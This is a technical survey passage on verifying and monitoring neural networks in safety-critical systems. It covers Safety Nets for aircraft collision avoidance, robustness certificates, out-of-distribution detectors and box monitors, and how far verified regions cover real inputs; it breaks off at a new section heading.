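In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built the first open-source Safety Nets. They used two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The horizontal system advises a pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports no conflict. The vertical system chooses among nine such messages about climbing and descending.

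Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored each point where the advice was wrong, instead of proving anything about boxes. The grid contains every input the networks will ever receive, so the aim is to memorise it. The researchers therefore trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
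|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the lookup table | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean time per input on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

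The times include both the search and the network's evaluation. They were measured on a fast desktop workstation, but collision-avoidance systems update only once per second, so a processor a thousand times slower would still be fast enough. Training took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical one.

Christensen and colleagues overstate the memory savings by comparing their totals with the 4 GiB table, which belongs to the much larger ACAS Xu. Neither test system has more than nine possible answers, so a plain table could store each one in a single byte. That would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take now. A more compact file format would shrink the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, a modest saving over the plain table.

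Storing only the best advice also discards the scores that the original tables hold for every possible action. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks to reproduce these scores because ACAS X uses them to choose an action when several aircraft are nearby.

A neural network would be more useful for the full systems, whose tables are too large to carry, than for the two test systems, which simplify the problem. In the horizontal test system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the full ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion points for each part of the problem that now has 53,792. For ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, the number would rise from about 4 million to 130 million.

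The network's error rate on those larger grids is unknown. If the rate for ACAS Xu stayed at 0.35%, each part would have about 4.2 million wrong points. In the compact format, a point with five coordinates takes 21 bytes, so 40 such parts would need about 3.5 GB for the lookup tables alone. This is not far below the size of the table the design is meant to replace. Better networks or tighter packing could reduce the total, but the tests on small systems do not show that the approach scales.

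Agreeing with the table and avoiding collisions are also different properties. Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove the second directly. They computed all the ways an encounter could develop if the pilot followed the network's advice and both aircraft stayed within given limits on acceleration or turn rate. If none of these led to a near collision, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation, the system was safe under those limits. Their vertical networks matched the table only 94.9% of the time, yet the method could still prove them safe against an intruder in level flight. A Safety Net would have stored all of those mismatches, including the harmless ones.

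### What rounding does to the guarantee

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. The Safety Net of Christensen and colleagues therefore rounds each live input to the nearest grid point before it consults the lookup table or the network. Write q(x) for the grid point nearest to the input x, and T for the original table. Their check of every point establishes

for every x within the grid's limits: the system's advice for x is T(q(x)).

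The box proofs of Damour and colleagues establish something different:

for every x in a verified box: the network's advice for x is advice that T gives at a corner of that box.

The box proof covers the network's behaviour on the actual input, while the grid check guarantees only the advice for a rounded version of that input. Whether that advice is also good for the actual input depends on how fine the grid is.

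The horizontal grid is coarse in places. Its bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 11,000 feet, this shifts its apparent position by about 860 feet, more than the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. The grid's values for the time until the aircraft are closest also jump from 40 to 60 seconds. If 52 seconds remain, rounding to the nearest value gives 60, so the system acts as if it had eight extra seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer instead round the time down, which would give 40.

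Removing the rounding would not solve the problem, because a network can be right at two neighbouring grid points and wrong between them. Consider a network with one input:

h(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

Suppose a positive output means "turn" and the correct advice is never to turn. The output is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so both grid points pass the check. But at x = 0.5 the output is 0.1, so the aircraft turns. Verifying the whole interval would have found this error. Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only points, and they leave extending it to continuous intervals for future work. They also note that earlier table-based versions of ACAS X blended the scores of neighbouring grid points instead of rounding to one of them.

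Because the grid has a finite number of points, engineers can run the deployed program on every one of them, on the actual hardware. Unlike a box proof about exact real numbers, this check covers the rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic. Checking all the points of both systems would take about half an hour at the workstation's speed.

The runtime check must also confirm that an input is within the grid's limits before rounding it. The horizontal grid ends at 56,000 feet, so rounding alone would treat an aircraft at 85,000 feet as if it were at 56,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues note that simple range checks can detect inputs outside the limits, which the surrounding system must then handle. In their horizontal system, a range check on speed would reject any encounter in which either aircraft was not flying at exactly 200 feet per second.

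### The argument for the regulator

EASA's guidance for machine learning in aviation lists objectives that a manufacturer should meet. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets several of them automatically. They focus on three from Issue 02, the current published version:

- LM-04 asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. Since the check covers every grid point, Christensen and colleagues argue that the difference is exactly zero.
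- LM-10 asks the manufacturer to verify the trained network against its requirements. Here, the table is the requirement, and the check compares every answer with it.
- IMP-11 asks for the same verification once the network is part of the final system.

The argument is convincing for the grid points but weaker if the operational design domain includes all the continuous positions between them, as it does for a real aircraft. Christensen and colleagues also count the check as evidence for LM-12, which concerns stability. However, correct answers at every grid point do not show that small changes in the input have small effects. Near the midpoint between two grid points with different advice, a tiny change in the input can change the advice.

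EASA's proposed Issue 03 of the guidance renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 into two, one for limits predicted in advance and one for limits confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say a Safety Net meets only the second, because the predicted limits for large networks are still too loose. They expect LM-10 and IMP-11 to carry over almost unchanged, but have not yet mapped their full list to the new version.

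Neither version is a binding rule. EASA describes Issue 02, published in March 2024, as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although manufacturers can use it to prepare for approval. EASA (2026) published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August, but it was still a proposal in early December. EASA is developing the binding rules separately. It published its first proposal for them in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. For now, the claim that Safety Nets meet EASA's objectives is an argument by their developers, and the objectives may change.

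### Proving the property around the current input

A system can try to prove the property around each input as it arrives, instead of storing verified regions. It then needs no search, because the input is at the centre of its own region. If the proof fails, the system abstains and the fallback takes over. This approach saves memory but adds computation to every decision. Engineers also cannot list in advance the inputs on which the system will abstain, as they can with a Safety Net.

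The method that needs the least computation uses a limit on how quickly the network's scores can change. Suppose the top label's lead over any other label changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. If its smallest lead at the current input is m, no change smaller than m/K can alter the label, so the network is robust within radius ε whenever m > Kε. With K = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead must exceed 0.6, so a lead of 0.9 is enough, but the system must abstain if the lead is 0.5.

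Leino and colleagues (2021) built this test into the network as an extra output that means "abstain", and trained the network with it in place. Engineers calculate K once, after training, so at runtime the proof takes little more computation than running the network normally. But K must hold everywhere, so if the network's output changes quickly in one part of the input space, the system may abstain in another part where the answer is stable.

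Randomized smoothing works even when nobody can calculate a useful K. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and chooses the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top label has a probability p greater than 1/2, then this majority answer stays the same within a radius of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The system can't know p exactly, so it uses a lower limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence, and abstains if the limit is not above 1/2.

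The radius depends strongly on the number of copies. Suppose σ is 0.25, the confidence level is 99.9%, and all the copies receive the same label. With 100 copies, the lower limit on p is 0.933 and the radius is 0.38. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.95. A radius two and a half times as large therefore takes a thousand times as much computation, which is hard to justify for a vehicle that must decide ten times a second. The proof also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. Because the proof is statistical, up to one certificate in a thousand may be invalid at 99.9% confidence, which could mean one every 100 seconds at ten decisions per second.

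Both methods prove only that the label is stable around the current input, not that it is right.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead checks a property of the system's future behaviour. The "neural certificate" is a second network, B, that assigns a number to every state of the physical system. B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. A third condition limits how fast B can fall as it approaches zero, so that it can never drop below zero. If all three conditions hold, the system can never become unsafe.

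Proving them for every state is expensive for the same reason that large grids are. If a grid needs 100 points along each dimension, a system with six dimensions needs 10¹² points. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. The monitor therefore checks only the states that the system could reach soon. At each step, it:

1. observes the current state,
2. calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a certain time, and
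3. verifies the certificate's conditions throughout that region.

The monitor must look far enough ahead for a fallback to act. If the system needs h seconds to reach safety and the monitor observes it every ε seconds, the monitor looks 2ε + h seconds ahead. The extra 2ε covers the time one check takes to finish and the wait until the next result arrives. The car from the previous section needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 seconds, the monitor would have to look 4.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes within ε seconds, the monitor raises an alarm at least h seconds before the system reaches a state where the certificate fails.

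The savings are smaller than the comparison with a single path suggests, because the monitor has to check a region covering every path the system might take. If that region is a tenth as wide as the whole space in each of the six dimensions, a grid over it needs a million points, compared with 100 for a single path. A longer stopping time makes the region larger and the check slower. The region may also include states the system never reaches, which would cause false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the calculated region contains every state the system does reach, which requires correct limits on how the system can move.

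## What do novelty detectors measure instead?

Exact tests that cover a whole input space are infeasible for cameras because an image contains too many numbers. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it is also impossible to list every conceivable driving situation the images might show. A conventional safety monitor avoids this problem by checking rules about measured quantities such as speed. Dario and colleagues explain that this approach is hard to apply to vision, because often only another neural network can extract the relevant quantities, and a safety engineer cannot interpret a rule about individual neuron values.

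Camera systems therefore tend to use novelty detectors, which score how unusual an input is. Engineers can build one from training data, without proving anything about the network.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a number, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

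The detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low, which happens when the logits do not clearly favour one label. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (12, 4, 3) and (9, 1, 0) both give the first label a probability of 99.95%, although every logit in the second list is lower. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

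E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

This "energy" is about −12 for the first list and −9 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. The training loss cannot guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit, while the energy changes. The case for the energy score is therefore mainly empirical.

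A second kind of detector measures distance between features, the values that the network computes just before the logits. Write e(x) for the features of x, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest value, over all classes c, of

(e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

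The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score when it occurs in the first feature and 25 when it occurs in the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from the input to the closest stored training examples.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The novelty score is the squared error of the rebuilt version, ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖², where enc compresses and dec rebuilds. An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs is expected to rebuild others badly. Suppose two sensors always agreed during training, and the autoencoder learned to store their average and output it twice. It rebuilds (0.6, 0.6) perfectly, but turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.32. It also rebuilds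 (50, 50) perfectly, even if every training input was far from that point.

Density detectors estimate how thickly the training data cluster around an input. A normalizing flow, for example, is a network that maps each input x reversibly to a point z, so that the training inputs form a standard Gaussian cloud. If g is the density of that cloud, the density at x is

log p(x) = log g(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

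where the last term corrects for how much the map stretches space around x. A low density triggers the alarm.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that novelty detectors' scores are poor substitutes for the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and a random dog had a more unusual Mahalanobis score than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence scores can also make familiar inputs look novel. For example, a photograph containing several objects may get an uncertain label even though it comes from the training distribution.

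Novelty detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. In a difficult test, the classifier still ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and foreign images in the wrong order, even with features from the largest network they tried.

### A monitor made of boxes

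Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor that resembles a membership test. Engineers construct it after training the network:

1. Choose a layer near the output and run the training images through the network.
2. For each correctly classified image, record the values of the neurons in that layer.
3. Within each class, group similar records into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.

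At runtime, the monitor looks up the boxes for the label the network gave the new image. It accepts the image if the neuron values lie in one of those boxes, and otherwise raises an alarm.

Their worked example has two neurons and two classes, A and B. The four training inputs of class A produced the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. When the network labels a new input A, the monitor accepts it if the neurons' values are (0.45, 0.50), but raises an alarm if they are (0.45, 0.40), because 0.40 is below the second neuron's range for A.

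On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 images of digits in about two seconds while covering four layers. More elaborate shapes fit the recorded values more tightly, but the ones Henzinger and colleagues tried took 121 seconds for a single layer and still detected less than boxes on four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also kept boxes to limit computation.

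This test is exact, but the box is not a verified region. It summarizes the values that the training images produced, and nobody has proved anything about other images whose values fall in the same range. Henzinger and colleagues note that a point inside a box need not belong to the box's class. Proving that every point in the box for A leads the remaining layers to output A would not solve this, because the monitor already has the network's label. The proof would not establish that the image really shows an A, since very different images can produce the same neuron values.

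Henzinger and colleagues prove that if no further example of the known classes would enlarge the boxes, every alarm is genuine, meaning that the input does not belong to the class the network predicted. They simulated this condition by adding the test images to the boxes before testing on them, but nobody can confirm that it holds in deployment. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but larger boxes also accept more unfamiliar inputs. In one test with five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms on images that the network classified correctly.

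### A limit on every detector

Some foreign inputs are hard to detect whichever novelty score is used. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the foreign inputs, and A the set of inputs that trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate here is the share of in-distribution inputs that trigger the alarm, a = P(A). The detection rate is Q(A).

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between P(B) and Q(B) for any set of inputs B. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since A is one of the possible sets B,

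Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q), and therefore Q(A) ≤ a + TV(P, Q).

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 during training, and a fault moves the mean to 2. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.68, so a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of normal readings can catch at most 73% of faulty ones. The best possible test at that false-alarm rate flags readings above 1.645 and catches 64%.

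That test requires knowing that the fault raises the readings. A density detector built without this information would flag readings above 1.96 and below −1.96. Even with a perfect model of the training distribution, it would catch only 52% of faulty readings, because half of its false alarms would come from low readings, which the fault hardly ever produces.

Averaging four independent readings lets the best test catch 99% of faults at the same false-alarm rate. Consecutive camera frames are far from independent, though, and waiting for several frames delays the alarm.

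### What training data cannot teach

The sensor example assumes that the designer knows P. In practice, an algorithm has only a sample from P and usually no foreign inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, asked when that is enough. They call detection learnable for a family of problems if, as the training sample grows, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors allows, at a rate that holds for every problem in the family.

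Overlap between familiar and foreign inputs generally prevents any algorithm from learning the best decision in every case. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and foreign ones between 0.5 and 1.5. The best decision for a reading of 0.7 is to accept it if foreign inputs are rare and reject it if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common they will be.

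Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either foreign or a familiar kind that the sample missed. They also show that detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn detection across all non-overlapping problems only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the result offers little practical reassurance.

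These theorems concern detectors that must work for every problem in a very broad family, so they do not rule out a detector that works for a particular camera and a particular kind of foreign image. Fang and colleagues identify narrower families where detection is learnable, and conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give one such condition in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They first strengthen the negative result by disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They show that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that a detector can be learned, even if the number of examples required may vary from problem to problem. But if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign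 input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of grid cells does for exact tests. The designer must also know τ, and cannot learn it from examples of familiar inputs alone.

### When foreign images look more likely

A novelty detector based on a density model can accept unfamiliar images more readily than images like those the model was trained on, even though the model estimates the training distribution directly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports an example using a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. It measures how many bits per value the model would need to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per value, and photographs of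 house numbers took 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the photographs of house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average.

Two other types of density model behaved the same way. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than images of house numbers.

Part of the explanation is that a high density does not mean a high probability. In a Gaussian cloud with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's density is typical instead of whether it is high. The method corrected some failures, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

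*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also explains why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them high density. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they occupy an extremely thin part of the space, and a high density multiplied by a tiny volume gives almost no probability. The paper's detector accepts an input only if its density is high and the model's distribution around it extends in enough directions. It matched or beat the best existing detectors that used the same models.

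A third approach, described in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), compares each image's features with those of stored training images and adds more noise to the image the less similar they are. Noise makes an image more complex and so lowers its density. This corrected the ordering across ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, so it was evidently the feature comparison that told the images apart. That makes the method closer to a feature-distance detector than to a density detector.

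Better density models cannot solve the problem alone. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities depend on how the data are encoded. Suppose a reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so that 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If the system stores x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), and 0.1 has nine times the density of 0.9. Both densities are exactly right and both encodings contain the same information, but a density threshold would reject low readings in the first case and high readings in the second. Researchers can now explain much of the original finding and avoid it on standard datasets, although *Resultant* (2024) still describes the finding's fundamental causes as unresolved.

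### What an acceptance implies

If a membership test accepts an input, the proved property holds for that input, no matter how strange it looks or what distribution it came from. Acceptance by a novelty detector guarantees only that the input's score met the detector's threshold.

| Check | What an acceptance establishes |
|---|---|
| Membership test | The proved property holds for this input |
| Softmax confidence | The logits clearly favour one label |
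| Energy | The logits are high enough overall |
| Feature distance | The features are close to those of training examples |
| Reconstruction error | The autoencoder can rebuild the input |
| Density | The model's density at the input is high enough |
| Box monitor | The watched neuron values lie in a recorded box for the predicted label |

Engineers can gather more evidence by measuring the network's errors on inputs the detector accepts. If the network makes 20 errors on 10,000 accepted test images, its estimated error rate is 0.2%. That estimate applies to future accepted images only if they come from the same distribution as the accepted test images, which is the assumption the detector is meant to check. The detector will still accept an image from a different distribution if its novelty score is ordinary, and the 0.2% estimate doesn't cover such images.

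### Tying detectors to the operational domain

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, object that "differ significantly from the training data" is too vague a basis for a safety claim. They propose to judge a detector against the operational domain that people have specified for the system. Two of their requirements concern the set of inputs that the detector accepts:

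- The set must lie inside the operational domain. If the system is not meant to drive in snow, the detector must reject snowy images.
- The set must contain only inputs on which the network's prediction is certain. For test purposes, Cheng and colleagues suggest checking that the prediction is correct and looking at what the network predicts after small random changes to the image.

Engineers can test each requirement separately. Proving either would be difficult, so Cheng and colleagues suggest statistical tests on sampled images. For instance, if a detector rejects every one of 3,000 independently sampled snowy images, engineers can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 0.1% of such images.

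Development teams need images from outside the domain to meet the first requirement, but they often don't have them. Cheng and colleagues suggest releasing the sensors first as part of a driver assistance feature. Owners would use the feature in all reasonable conditions, and the manufacturer could collect images for a year before offering automated driving in a narrower domain.

The domain also has to be defined by conditions visible in images. If the domain is the city of Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish it from other German cities. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend specifying visible attributes such as weather or the features of pedestrians. A system could check a limit on location directly by comparing its satellite position with a stored map.

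Meeting only the first requirement would not be enough. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the network made almost as many errors inside the operational domain as outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. A rare European sign is inside the detector's domain, while a Chinese sign is outside it. The network may still fail on the rare European sign because few training images contained one. The second requirement addresses such cases, if the test images include them.

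Writing down the domain is difficult, since engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes how to derive the domain from data instead of having experts write it by hand. This could capture dependencies between conditions that experts miss. But if engineers use the same data to define the domain, train the network and build the detector, a gap in the data can appear in all three, and the domain no longer provides an independent check.

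## Which familiar inputs lie outside every verified region?

An input can look just like the training data and still have no certificate. A novelty detector does not flag such an input and is not designed to. It scores inputs by comparing them with the training data, while the verified region depends on which proofs somebody attempted and completed. Suppose engineers train a network, build a density detector from the training images, and only then run a verifier. Every image gets the same novelty score before and after verification, although the verified region was empty before and now contains whatever the verifier could certify. A better detector does not help, because it accepts familiar inputs more reliably, including the uncertified ones.

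Dario and colleagues use the term "in-distribution errors" for familiar inputs on which a network fails, and note that engineers can rarely work out why a particular one occurs. Uncertified familiar inputs are a different set. The network handles many of them correctly, and some in-distribution errors have a robustness certificate, because the certificate proves only that the network's answer is consistent across nearby inputs, not that it is correct.

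### Why the certificate is missing

An input may have no certificate because the property is false there. In the two-input network, readings of (1.2, 1.0) produce a speed command of 0.70, so no verifier can prove that the command stays within 1/2. Engineers have to retrain the network or leave such readings to the fallback.

The property may also be true but too hard for the verifier to prove. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof over the whole safe polytope, where both readings lie between 0 and 1.25 and their sum is at most 2. The verifier again bounds each neuron by a straight line, which over this wider range is z ≤ 0.4x. Adding the two bounds gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The true maximum is 0.5, which this bound is too loose to prove. Checking each activation pattern separately would give the exact maximum, but a larger network can have so many patterns that the verifier runs out of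 time.

Finally, an input may lie outside every verified region because nobody tried to verify a region containing it. If the engineer submitted only the box from 0 to 1, readings of (1.2, 0.5) have no certificate, even though the limit holds there and the proof would be easy.

Verification results on real networks show the first two causes together. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to check whether any change of up to 0.2 per pixel could make a network mislabel a particular handwritten 1. The verifier found altered images that received three of the nine wrong labels. For the other six, it reached its ten-minute limit without an answer. The counterexamples prove that the network is not robust at this radius, but they do not show that it mislabels the original image.

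Accounting for rounding can also remove a network's certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calculates robustness certificates that allow for the deployed network's rounding errors. For one CIFAR-10 network and a radius of 0.141, the certified share of test images fell from 46% under exact arithmetic to between 19% and 33%, depending on the version of the rounding analysis. For a network that classifies small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, the share fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The certifier rejected the CIFAR-10 network at 16-bit precision because the bounds would have been valid but useless. These losses do not show that rounding changed any label.

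Networks are often not robust around ordinary images, so robustness cannot be verified there. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained to resist small malicious changes. The networks were less robust on test images further from the training data. The researchers estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images were already in "blind spots", where the network labels the image correctly but a small change can fool it. Slightly adjusting the contrast of handwritten digits or adding a grey background hardly affected accuracy but made the networks easy to fool. Networks trained for provable robustness had the same weakness, because that training secures guarantees only around the training images.

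### How far a new image lies from the stored ones

The obvious verified regions to store for an image classifier are balls around its training images. The share of new images, from the same source as the training images, that fall inside at least one ball is a better measure of coverage than the share of pixel space inside the balls, because nearly all of pixel space is random static that no camera will produce.

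For handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues put that share at 0%. Any two images of the same digit differ by more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, so a ball of radius 0.05 around one image contains no other image of that digit. This radius was the largest in the 2021 edition of an annual verification competition. The result depends on the radius, and networks trained for certification can have larger verified radii, such as the 0.4 in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues.

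For CIFAR-10, the distances come from research on privacy, where they serve as a yardstick for how well an attacker has reconstructed a training image. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, found the closest training image to each held-out image. The average squared difference was 0.1284 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is 0.0321 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 values, so the typical Euclidean distance is

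√(3,072 × 0.0321) ≈ 9.9.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, measured 0.0291, which gives a distance of about 9.5 if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers usually certify CIFAR-10 networks at much smaller radii:

| Certified radius | Typical distance to the nearest training image, divided by the radius |
|---|---|
| 0.141 | 70 |
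| 0.75 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

Some pairs are much closer than these averages. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) identified about 800 of the 10,000 test images as near-duplicates of other images in the dataset. Two images at a distance of 1 differ by about 0.018 per value, or fewer than five steps on a 255-step scale, so they would look the same to a person. Any test image inside a ball of radius 1 should therefore be a near-duplicate, so the balls should cover at most roughly 8% of the test images.

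The true share is probably much lower. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) notes that near-duplicates can differ in contrast, hue or position. Such changes add up over thousands of values. Brightening every value by five steps moves an image a distance of 1.09, enough to put it outside the ball.

The balls could be larger without conflicting with the labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), every CIFAR-10 test image differed by at least 0.22 in some pixel value from every training image of another class. That is seven times the usual radius of 0.031 for this distance measure. The radii are therefore small mainly because of limitations in the networks and verifiers.

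### How many balls would cover the data

More training images would bring the balls closer to new images, but the number required grows extremely fast. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the common assumption that real data vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The number of independent directions in which the data vary is the intrinsic dimension, k. Photographs of a rigid object on a turntable, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many pixels they contain. If the data fill a flat k-dimensional surface of volume V, the number of balls of radius r that covers it is proportional to

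V / rᵏ.

Halving the radius therefore multiplies the number of balls by 2ᵏ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks on two flat squares with sides of length 20, where k is 2. A grid of points that covered both squares needed 450 balls of radius 1, 1,682 of radius 0.5, and 6,498 of radius 0.25, so the number roughly quadrupled with each halving.

The same rule gives a rough estimate for CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images leave a typical gap of 9.9. If the images varied in only ten independent directions, reducing the gap to 1 would multiply the number of images needed by 9.9¹⁰, or about nine billion, for a total of more than 400 trillion. With 20 directions, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁴. The surface is not really flat and nobody knows its exact dimension, but these details do not change the conclusion that the number of images needed is impractically large.

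The squares also show why the covered share of pixel space is misleading. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the 225 balls of radius 1 around a square's grid points contain every point of the square. But by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, covering everything within a distance of 1 from the square would take at least 195,000 balls, so the 225 fill at most about 0.1% of that volume. A membership test would accept every clean image from the square, but sensor noise moves images off the square, possibly outside every ball.

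### Regions that are not balls

A ball allows the same amount of change in every direction, but a verified region can have any shape. Geng and colleagues define regions by which neurons are on and which are off. They run the training images of a digit through the network and record which neurons are nearly always on and which are nearly always off. The region consists of all images that produce this pattern. An image can belong to it even if it is far from every training image.

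The threshold for "nearly always" determines the size of the region. A lower threshold adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. The results for the digit 1 were:

| Share of training images in which a neuron must behave the same way | Matching test images of a 1, out of 1,135 | Does the network label every matching image a 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) | No, the verifier found counterexamples |
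| 99% | 959 (84%) | Yes, proved |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | Yes, because the region lies inside the one above |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | Yes, for the same reason |

The jump from 0% to 84% is less useful at runtime than it looks because, as with the box monitor, a proof about the network's label does not establish that a matching image shows a 1. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits matched the pattern. This is encouraging, but it is statistical evidence about familiar images and not part of the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for the fewest neurons with which the proof still succeeds, since removing a neuron from the pattern can enlarge the region.

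### What certified accuracy measures

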